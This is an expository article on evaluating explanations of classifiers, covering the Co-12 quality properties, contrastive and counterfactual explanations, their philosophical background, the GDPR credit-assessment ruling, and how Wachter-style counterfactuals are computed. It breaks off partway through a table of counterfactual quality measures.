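# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of classifiers, and how the quality of explanations is tested

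## Classifiers, explanations and the properties a good explanation should have

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes. A bank's classifier takes a loan application and returns "grant" or "refuse", and the classifier in a birdwatching app takes a photograph and returns the name of a species. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's internal numbers, adjusting them until the model's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. A modern neural network has millions of these numbers, too many for a person to work out the model's rules from them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to tell people why a model gave the output it did. Its researchers have published hundreds of methods for producing explanations, but they have had much more trouble agreeing on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

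### The classifier and its explanations

Let *f* be the classifier and *x* an input. The classifier computes a score *s*(*x*, *y*) for each class *y*, and its output *f*(*x*) is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is where the two highest scores are equal, and it separates inputs that *f* puts in different classes. If a bank looked only at income and debt, each applicant would be a point in a plane and the boundary would be a curve. A refused applicant close to the curve would need only a small change in income or debt to cross it.

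Photographs have many more dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A neural network turns this list, layer by layer, into other lists, often much shorter, and computes the class scores from the last one. Each of these intermediate lists is called a latent representation of the image. The individual numbers in it may not correspond to anything a person could name, which is a large part of why image classifiers are hard to explain.

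An explanation method, *e*, is a procedure for explaining *f*. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review that much of the later work builds on, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as anything that presents a model's reasoning, inner workings or outward behaviour in terms a person can understand. They write a local explanation, which concerns one decision, as *e*(*f*(*x*)), and a global explanation, which concerns the whole model, as *e*(*f*). Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give an example of each in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why they were rejected, while an astronomer who has trained a model on galaxies wants to know which features govern galaxy formation in general.

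Explanations can also be either post-hoc or built-in. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. A built-in explanation is part of the model's own computation, so *e* and *f* are the same thing. A short list of if-then rules is the simplest example. The part-prototype models that Nauta and Seifert (2023) review in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* apply the same idea to images. A built-in explanation is not necessarily a good one. Nauta and colleagues cite the objections that even a transparent model becomes too hard to understand once it is large enough, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones.

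Three forms of explanation matter most here.

- **Feature importance** gives each input feature a number for its contribution. For a refused loan it might read: income −0.4, existing debt −0.3, years at current address +0.1. For an image, the numbers belong to pixels or regions, and software draws them as a heatmap over the picture.
- **A counterfactual explanation** is a changed version of the input, *x*′, that the classifier puts in another class. The same applicant might learn that the bank's model would have granted the loan had the income been €3,000 higher.
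- **A prototype** is a typical example, or part of one, to which the classifier's input bears a resemblance. A birdwatcher might see the red throat in the new photograph next to a red throat from a training picture of a ruby-throated hummingbird.

The boundaries between these forms are loose. Nauta and colleagues give counterfactuals no category of their own, since a counterfactual answers a different kind of question and can do so in several formats. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger review, groups counterfactuals with prototypes because both are examples one could feed to the classifier.

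### Looking right and being right

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell ducks from chickens, and every duck in its training pictures was on water. It correctly labels a picture of a duck on a pond, but the heatmap explaining that label highlights the pond and not the bird. If the classifier does rely on the water, the heatmap is accurate, even though most people would call it a bad explanation. It also reveals that the classifier will fail on ducks on land.

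Coherence and correctness are separate properties of an explanation. Coherence is how well the explanation agrees with what people already believe, and correctness is whether it is true of the model. Many papers call coherence "plausibility" and correctness "faithfulness". The pond heatmap has low coherence and high correctness.

Judging an explanation by eye confuses the quality of the explanation with the quality of the model. Dembinsky and colleagues set out four combinations, according to whether the model and the explanation method are each sound or faulty. A heatmap that neatly covers the duck in an image may come from a sound method applied to a sound model, or from a faulty method that happens to mark the bird while the model is using the pond. An odd heatmap may be an accurate account of a bad model or an inaccurate account of a good one. A person who trusts appearances reaches the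 right conclusion only when the model and the method are both sound. Otherwise, they may lose confidence in a model that works or, more dangerously, gain confidence in one that does not.

A heatmap can look convincing without showing what the classifier relied on. Nauta and colleagues recount a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any picture without using the classifier. A viewer who expects the classifier to use the duck in a picture will take the duck's outline as the reason for the answer "duck".

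### The Co-12 properties

A single rating of "good" hides such differences, so Nauta and colleagues split explanation quality into twelve properties. They gathered these from earlier conceptual work and named them Co-12 because each property's name starts with "Co".

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Whether the explanation is true of the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
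| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs, and models that behave identically, get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether the explanation of one class differs from the explanation of another |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Whether the features in the explanation, and their interactions, make sense to people |
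| Presentation | Compactness | How short the explanation is |
| Presentation | Composition | In what format and order it appears |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes a measure of certainty, and how accurate that measure is |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the needs and expertise of the person reading it |
| User | Coherence | How well it agrees with what people already believe |
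| User | Controllability | How far a user can correct it or interact with it |

No single property is enough to make an explanation good. Dembinsky and colleagues show this with two explanations that give no information about a particular decision. A heatmap that highlights the entire image is complete, because it leaves out nothing the model used. An explanation that names the same concept for every input is perfectly consistent, continuous and compact.

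The first five content properties matter most because they concern the relation between the explanation and the classifier. Researchers can test them by experiment on *f* and *e*, without asking people's opinions. Covariate complexity also belongs to the content, but it depends on what the reader can understand. The presentation and user properties matter only once the content is sound, because an explanation that gives the wrong cause misleads people more when it is short, clear and welcome. Dembinsky and colleagues rank their own list similarly, with truth to the model as the foundation, followed by stability, and then brevity and agreement with human expectations. Contrastivity also matters because it concerns whether an answer to "why this class rather than that one?" distinguishes the two classes.

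Other lists are possible. Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness into a single property, fidelity, because, they argue, a heatmap that omits a decisive feature misrepresents the model. They place contrastivity under agreement with human expectations, and they drop composition, context, confidence and controllability as matters of presentation, individual users or extra information. However, it is useful to keep correctness and completeness separate, because an incorrect explanation needs a different remedy from an incomplete one. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, compare the two properties to precision and recall, two standard measures of a search. If the duck classifier uses the water and the beak, a heatmap of the beak alone is wholly correct but half complete. A heatmap of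 water, beak and sky is complete, but a third of it is wrong.

In practice, researchers choose which of these properties to test. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers for time series such as sensor readings, uses three tests that together relate to correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence.

### How much testing researchers do

Nauta and colleagues drew up the twelve properties to sort the existing literature. In May 2021 they searched the titles of papers published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept 361 after removing workshop papers, tutorials and work on other subjects. Of the papers they kept, 312 introduced a new explanation method.

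Of those 312 papers, 33% relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that the authors may have picked because they looked convincing. 58% measured something and 22% ran a user study; a paper could do both. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, so about one new method in twenty was tested with them. Most papers that measured anything covered only one or two of the twelve properties, and in the 73 that covered exactly one, that property was often coherence. Measurement became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed near 20%.

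The best source on current practice is *Position*, a paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) from the machine learning conference ICML. They had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, at three large machine learning conferences. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

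The share of papers with user studies has probably changed very little since 2020. The newer review's figure is about half the older one's, but the two reviews cover different conferences and select papers differently, and the newer one records what papers claim. At CVPR and ACL, the main conferences for computer vision and language processing, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 19% and 20% of the 2025 papers, close to the older average.

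*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Of the 18,254 papers it found on explainable AI, only 128, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people. The true share must be higher, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not "user study". Even if the count were ten times too low, the paper points out, the share would be only 7%.

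Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had worked with post-hoc explanations. When asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. When asked how they had checked correctness, 44% said they had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which is a test of coherence. About 15% had not checked and assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Three quarters still reported that the explanations had helped moderately or significantly.

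Dembinsky and colleagues collected measures of explanation quality from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups, but few of these measures come with a threshold for what counts as good. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) complain that authors still introduce measures without stating which property they capture. Ready-made software helps only in part. According to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), Quantus had the widest coverage of the toolkits in a comparative survey, but it covers only six of the twelve properties.

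### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the scheme that most researchers use to describe how a test relates to real use. Its three levels differ in who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation gives real users a real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to do so, and the researcher counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help with the same task. Success is strong evidence because the experiment directly measures what the system is for. But experts are expensive and scarce, and Suh and colleagues found a number of studies with only two or three. Even in medicine, where the case for such tests is strongest, they are often missing. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán,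 Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) narrowed their search to 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82. They rejected 84 because they had no user study and 18 because the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged predictions of breast cancer.

Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the real task with a simpler one that keeps its essence. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (a measure known as simulatability), or work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Such experiments are cheaper, draw on far more people and let the researcher control conditions such as time pressure, but success on the simple task may not carry over to the real one. The results also depend on the question asked. *Beyond Satisfaction*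 (2025) cites reviews in which many studies relied on participants' own ratings of satisfaction and trust, and Suh and colleagues found studies that compared the new method with an obviously defective alternative. Ratings favour simple explanations that match expectations, so a method can be rated poorly for correctly showing that the model relies on the pond.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Instead, the researcher computes a stand-in for quality, such as the length of the explanation or the drop in the classifier's score after deleting the features that the explanation ranks highest. This is quick and repeatable, and it suits methods too immature to test on users and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. It can also handle the thousands of variants produced by small changes in a method's settings. It has a more basic advantage for testing correctness,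 because people cannot see what a neural network computed, so their approval is no evidence that an explanation describes that computation. However, the stand-in is hard to choose. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had already shown that the kind of model or measure was sensible.

That condition has mostly not been met. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers treat the levels separately and improve their scores without finding out whether a better score helps anyone. A counterfactual can match the decision boundary exactly and still be useless to an applicant, for example if it requires the applicant to be ten years younger. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating a property such as stability or brevity as a hypothesis about a particular task, and replacing human tests with an automatic score only after an experiment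 has shown that the score predicts how well people perform that task.

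## What a contrastive question asks and what a counterfactual answers

### Fact and foil

Suppose a bank's classifier grants a loan whenever income exceeds debts by at least €20,000. It refuses a loan to a woman with an income of €30,000 and debts of €13,000, but grants one to her brother, who has the same income and debts of €8,000. When she asks why the bank refused her, she may mean "why did it refuse my loan rather than grant it?" or "why did it refuse me rather than my brother?" Both questions have the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened, called the fact, and Q is the alternative that did not happen, called the foil.

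In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton uses foils to explain why people accept different explanations of the same event. An Indian farmer may blame a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame it on the government's failure to store food. The farmer compares this year with other years, and the official compares India with other countries that also had a drought.

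According to Lipton, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Smith has developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones has not, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had syphilis. By this test, the woman's debts explain why the bank refused her rather than her brother, but her income does not, because his is the same.

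David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, also separates plain why-questions from contrastive ones, but his condition is different. It requires a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects that this condition accepts too many causes. The woman's income helped to cause her refusal, and it would not have caused her brother to be refused, since his own income would have done that. Her income therefore meets Lewis's condition, although it does not distinguish her from him.

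Lipton concedes that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. There is only one thermometer when we ask why its mercury rose rather than fell, and only one application when we ask why the bank refused a loan rather than granted it. Lipton suggests reading such questions counterfactually, as questions about what would have been different beforehand if the outcome had been different. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, which is impossible. The same kind of comparison is easy with a classifier, because one can change a number in the application and run the model again.

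The question then has too many answers. The woman would have got the loan with €3,000 more income, with €3,000 less debt, or with any number of larger changes. Lipton argues that a well-chosen foil reduces the number of answers. The foil specifies the alternative outcome, and if it is another actual case, it also holds constant whatever the two cases share. The woman and her brother have the same income, so comparing them leaves their debts to explain the different outcomes. The foil "grant" doesn't reduce the number of answers, because it is the only alternative to "refuse".

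Counterfactual methods narrow the answers by closeness instead. On Lewis's account, "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds nearest to ours in which A is true. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, apply the idea of the closest possible world to automated decisions, where it means the smallest change that produces the outcome the person wants. Their method reverses the direction of the conditional by starting from the outcome and searching for the change. They also note that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure closeness, and that several varied counterfactuals may help an applicant more than the single closest one.

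Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to the attention of computer scientists. He surveyed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why P happened instead of Q, rather than just why P happened. He also found that they rarely want the complete cause and settle for one or two causes out of many. Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke shows why. A complete account of the smoke would list many things that the engine also needs in order to run normally, while an answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is much more likely to locate the fault.

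Miller makes a stronger claim than Lipton, who says only that many why-questions are contrastive. Miller's evidence comes from how people explain events and each other's behaviour. This evidence is a good reason to try contrastive explanations on classifiers, but it does not show that they work there.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Many researchers treat "counterfactual" and "contrastive" as synonyms. *Ranking counterfactual explanations* (Lim, Prade and Richard, 2025) uses the phrase "counterfactual (or contrastive)" and gives one definition for both. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) objects to this practice. A counterfactual explanation shows how a minimal change to the input could lead to a different outcome, whereas a contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes.

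A valid counterfactual can fail to answer a contrastive question. If a woman who was refused a loan asks why her brother got one, "With €3,000 more income you would have got the loan" doesn't answer her, because it doesn't compare her with her brother. "Your debts are higher than your brother's" does, but it doesn't include how far her debts would have to fall for her to get the loan.

A counterfactual can answer a contrastive question if its target class is the foil. With only two classes it always is, but with more the target may be some other class. If a birdwatcher asks why an app chose "ruby-throated hummingbird" rather than "rufous hummingbird", an altered photograph that the app labels "sparrow" does not answer the question. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions* recommends using the answer that the person would have given as the foil, so that the explanation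 addresses the gap in that person's reasoning.

### The model and the world

"With an income of €33,000, the classifier would have granted the loan" describes a calculation in which only the income changes and every other input stays the same. If the woman actually earns €3,000 more, other inputs may change too. She may have to move to a new job, and if the bank's model also uses years in the current job, that number drops to zero. She could then be refused again even with an income of €33,000.

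Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that their counterfactuals are about the model. They compare a classifier's output to a person's belief. Someone who trusts people born under Capricorn might truthfully say "if you were not a Capricorn, I would not trust you", even though birth dates have no effect on trustworthiness. Similarly, someone can state a true counterfactual about a classifier without knowing how the world works.

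In one experiment, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. For two Black students with below-average predictions, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction changed both the exam score and the student's race, to white. This is absurd as advice, but it is valuable evidence that the model's output depends on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the factors the decision depends on.

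Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people. Changing each number independently also works well for finding mistakes in the data. If a clerk mistyped a loan applicant's income, correcting it changes nothing else about her. They accept that a doctor choosing a treatment may need a counterfactual based on a causal model. The loan applicant may also need one when she moves from checking her file to deciding what to do.

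### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a different answer. DeepFool, a method for producing them, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class. With a suitable measure of distance, this is also a search for the nearest counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". An invisible change to a picture that turns "duck" into "chicken" reveals something true about the classifier but is of no use to a birdwatcher.

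Sparsity is one proposed way to tell counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks, but it doesn't always separate them. Wachter and colleagues observe that most attacks make tiny changes to many features, whereas a readable explanation changes only a few, but they also cite an attack that changes a single pixel. And in a photograph, a change that means something to people, such as a different beak, may involve hundreds of pixels.

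Plausibility is a better criterion. Adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and Wachter and colleagues argue that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is. Applying this criterion requires a way to tell which images are possible. In 2017 they thought researchers would have to solve that problem before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for natural images. The criterion also fails for tabular data, where an attack can look realistic, as when a loan applicant overstates her income by €3,000.

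Another way to tell adversarial examples from counterfactuals is to check whether the classifier's new answer is wrong, as it is for an adversarial example but need not be for a counterfactual. A person can judge this for the altered duck by looking at the picture, but nobody knows whether the same woman would have repaid the loan if she had earned €33,000 a year.

The remaining difference is purpose, since attackers want to deceive and explainers want to inform. Purpose belongs to the people who use *x*′ rather than to *x*′ itself, so the same *x*′ can serve both. For example, an honest applicant can use a counterfactual to learn what to improve, and a dishonest one can use it to learn which number to falsify.

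No single criterion separates the two in every case, so the distinction depends largely on the constraints that a method adds to the search. But if a classifier does change its answer because of invisible noise, a method that considers only realistic images will hide that weakness.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by the symptoms a patient doesn't have. A patient has a cough and a fever but no chills or phlegm, so the doctor concludes that it is flu rather than pneumonia. In 2018 Dhurandhar and colleagues built this pattern into the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) for neural networks. According to Lim and colleagues, CEM identifies both the features that support the outcome and the features whose absence keeps the outcome from changing.

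A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough, on its own, for the classifier to give the same class. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition to the input that would change the class. If *δ* stands for the part or the addition, then:

- for a pertinent positive, *δ* contains only what is present in *x*, and *f*(*δ*) = *f*(*x*);
- for a pertinent negative, *δ* contains only what is absent from *x*, and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

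For a handwritten 4 with an open top, the pertinent positive might be the angle on the left and part of the long downstroke, which the classifier still labels a 4 when everything else is removed. The pertinent negative might be a short stroke across the top, which would turn the 4 into a 9 if it were added. The explanation is then "this is a 4 because these strokes are present and that one is absent".

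In the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), only the pertinent negative is a counterfactual, and a restricted one, because it can add to the input but not remove anything. The pertinent positive does not change the predicted class, so it answers "why P?" without a foil. CEM accepts any other class as the foil for the pertinent negative and doesn't let the user choose it, so a user who wants to know why a digit was classified as a 4 rather than a 1 may be told why it wasn't a 9.

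CEM also depends on a clear meaning for "absent". In an image of a white digit on a black background, a black pixel means there is no ink at that point. In a colour photograph, no pixel value means "nothing here", and in a loan application, debts of €0 are themselves a fact about the applicant.

### Nine axioms and five types of counterfactual

Different methods provide different guarantees. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) work out which guarantees a method can provide at the same time. They assume that each feature has a finite number of possible values, and they treat a counterfactual as a set *E* of feature values, such as "income = €33,000", rather than as a whole changed input. They state nine axioms.

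| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs in the same class get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | *E* contains only values that *x* already has |
| Coreness | *E* contains only values shared by every input in the class of *x* |
| Sceptical Validity | Every input that differs from *x* in exactly the values in *E* is in another class |
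| Novelty | *E* contains no value that *x* already has |
| Strong Validity | No input containing *E* is in the class of *x* |
| Weak Validity | Putting *E* into *x* changes the class |

Their example is a classifier that chooses an outing for a friend from the weather and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
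| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, so the classifier chooses the mountain. If the weather had been freezing, the classifier would have chosen the cinema. "Freezing" therefore changes this decision and satisfies Weak Validity. But the classifier still chooses the mountain on a freezing day if the friend likes skiing, so "freezing" does not satisfy Strong Validity. "Hot" satisfies both, because the classifier never chooses the mountain on a hot day.

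Amgoud and Cooper prove that the axioms yield five types of counterfactual. Two are necessary reasons, of the form "if it had not been the case that *E*, the decision would have been different", and three are sufficient reasons, of the form "if it had been the case that *E*, the decision would have been different". A global reason applies to the whole class, while a local reason applies to one input. The last column gives the single values that qualify for the mild day with the climber.

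| Type | Condition on *E* | Mild, climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Every input without *E* is in another class | none |
| Sceptical necessary (local) | *E* is part of *x*, and replacing all its values with any others changes the class | mild; climbing |
| Global sufficient | Every input with *E* is in another class | hot; reading |
| Sceptical sufficient (local) | As for global sufficient, and every value in *E* is new to *x* | hot; reading |
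| Credulous sufficient (local) | Every value in *E* is new to *x*, and putting *E* into *x* changes the class | hot; freezing; reading; skiing |

The beach does have a global necessary reason, "hot", since the classifier never chooses the beach in other weather.

The impossibility results concern seven combinations of axioms that no method can satisfy for every classifier and input. Success appears in all seven. A method that always gives an explanation cannot also satisfy:

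1. Non-Triviality and Coreness;
2. Feasibility and Sceptical Validity;
3. Novelty and Strong Validity;
4. Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty;
5. Feasibility and Weak Validity;
6. Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility;
7. Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty.

Some of these conflicts follow almost directly from the definitions. Feasibility allows only values that the input already has, and Novelty excludes those values, so only the empty explanation satisfies both. Feasibility also rules out Weak Validity, because putting existing values back into an input changes nothing.

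The holiday table shows why others arise. The two mountain outings have no value in common, so Coreness leaves no explanation for them, and neither does Equivalence together with Feasibility. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier chooses the cinema, and no part of that input is a sceptical necessary reason. The classifier still chooses the cinema if the weather changes to mild, if the friend's interest changes to climbing, or if the weather changes to mild and the interest to skiing.

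Novelty and Strong Validity conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If both switches are down, putting one up turns the light on, but "this switch is up" does not guarantee that the light is on, because it is also off when both switches are up.

A designer who wants every applicant to get an answer therefore has to give something up. Nearly all existing methods, including CEM and the method of Wachter and colleagues, give up the guarantee. They keep Success, Novelty and Weak Validity, and produce credulous sufficient reasons. An income of €33,000 would reverse the woman's refusal, but the bank would still refuse another applicant with that income and debts of €20,000, and would refuse her too if her debts rose to that level before she applied again.

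If we give up Novelty instead, we can keep both Success and Strong Validity. The explanation becomes "an income of €33,000 together with debts of €13,000", which always leads to a loan under this classifier but repeats something that is already true of her. This longer version is probably better for someone who plans to act on it, because it states what must not change, but it is harder to produce. Testing Weak Validity takes a single run of the classifier, while testing Strong Validity means showing that every input containing *E* leads to the new outcome. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this second test is co-NP-complete, and so generally intractable, even for classifiers written as known Boolean formulas.

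Giving up Success allows sceptical reasons, but a method may then sometimes return no explanation. Even a credulous method can return none if it is restricted to changes within the person's power and the only changes that work involve age or another feature the person cannot alter.

Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people best where they exist, because one short statement covers every possible change. They infer this from research on people's preference for concise explanations, not from an experiment comparing the five types. A necessary reason leaves out which class the input would move to, and none of the nine axioms mentions a target class. If someone asks why the classifier chose the mountain rather than the beach, switching to "hot" is the only single change that answers the question, because switching to freezing weather, reading or skiing leads to the cinema.

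### Understanding, contesting and altering a decision

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals because of a problem they saw in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR gives people rights over decisions that computers make about them, but in 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that it contained no binding right to have such a decision explained. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, a part of the preamble without legal force. They argued that organisations should offer counterfactuals anyway, for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions and whether or not a human took part. This would spare companies from disclosing their models and applicants from having to understand them.

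They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and alter the next one. For the woman with the loan, the income counterfactual partly explains the decision, since it identifies a number that mattered, though not every number that did. It is most useful for contesting the decision. If the bank recorded €30,000 and she earns €33,000, she knows that she was refused because of the error. It is least dependable for altering the next decision, because it holds only if the bank keeps the same model and she can raise her income without changing anything else in her application.

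The Court of Justice of the European Union has since gone further than Wachter and colleagues thought the law did. Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

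The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" when a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The company must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

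The judgment is more cautious about counterfactuals. It says that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that such information "could in particular be appropriate". A counterfactual is therefore an acceptable option, at least for credit profiles, but not a duty. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention counterfactuals, and the Court did not require the change to be the smallest one or one that the person could make.

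The words "actually applied" matter more for the quality of explanations. A counterfactual computed on another model, or on a simplified copy, could be clear and brief but wrong about the decision that affected CK. She could not have discovered the error herself, because she had no way to run the company's model on altered data. The Court did provide for some outside scrutiny when a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

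## How counterfactual explanations are computed

A counterfactual search holds a trained classifier fixed and adjusts the input until the output matches the target class, whereas training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the model. Wachter and colleagues found that any software able to train the classifier could also run the search. Most later methods keep their basic search and add terms or restrictions to it.

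### Wachter's objective

Take a model that gives each input *x* a single score *s*(*x*), and let *t* be the score that the person needs. The search looks for the *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

*λ* · (*s*(*x*′) − *t*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term, the prediction loss, is the squared gap between the score of *x*′ and the target score. The second term is the distance between *x*′ and the original input. The weight *λ* sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance. If *λ* is too small, the sum is lowest when *x*′ is the same as the original input. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising *λ* each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

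Gradient descent finds each solution. It calculates how a tiny change in each feature would affect the sum, moves every feature a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats. The search can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step makes the sum larger even though a better solution exists further away. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

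The distance needs a common scale for features as different as euros and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical spread of feature *k*. To get it, one finds the median value of the feature, works out how far each person in the data is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. A change in a feature that varies widely between people then counts for less than an equal change in one that hardly varies. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged.

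The law school experiment shows how much the choice of distance affects the counterfactual. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual raised the grade average to 8.4, about twice the top of the usual American scale, and the exam score only to 20.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in grades counted as a short distance. With the distance above, the counterfactual left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

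Categorical features need special treatment because gradient descent changes values in small steps and can produce values that match no category. Wachter and colleagues used data that recorded race as 0 or 1, but their first counterfactuals contained values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They solved this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the counterfactual closest to the original input, which becomes slow when there are many categories.

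### A loan example

Suppose a bank uses this formula, with income in thousands of euros, and approves any applicant who scores 0 or more:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 1.5

An applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment scores 1.5 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the bank refuses the loan. Either an income of 46 or a record with no missed payments would bring the score to exactly 0. To compare the two changes, suppose that the spread of missed payments is 1 and the spread of income is either 10 or 20.

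| Counterfactual | Change | Distance if income's spread is 10 | Distance if income's spread is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 46 | +16 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| No missed payments | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The closest counterfactual is the one without the missed payment if the spread of incomes is 10, and the one with the higher income if the spread is 20. The bank's formula and the applicant are the same in both cases, so the closest counterfactual depends on how much other people's incomes vary. If more than half of all applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation of missed payments is 0, so the distance formula divides by zero and a programmer has to choose a spread by hand.

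The example also shows why the search has to raise *λ*. If missed payments are held fixed, income's spread is 10 and the target score is 0, the best solution with *λ* = 1 is to change nothing. Raising *λ* to 10 gives an income of 44, and raising it to 100 gives 45.8. The search approaches the boundary without reaching it, so the programmer has to set the target slightly above 0. If missed payments can also change, squared distance with the same spread would give an income of about 34.5 and 0.28 missed payments, but no applicant can have a fraction of a missed payment.

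Whichever spread is used, a counterfactual can include a change that the applicant can't make. "With no missed payments you would have got the loan" is true, but an applicant who has missed a payment can't undo it.

### Measuring a counterfactual

Researchers compare counterfactuals by six properties. In the table below, the formulas for validity, proximity, sparsity and diversity follow *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019). The condition for plausibility follows *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019), and that for actionability follows *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018).

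| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | *f*(*x*′) = *y*′ | The classifier puts *x*′ in the target class *y*′ |
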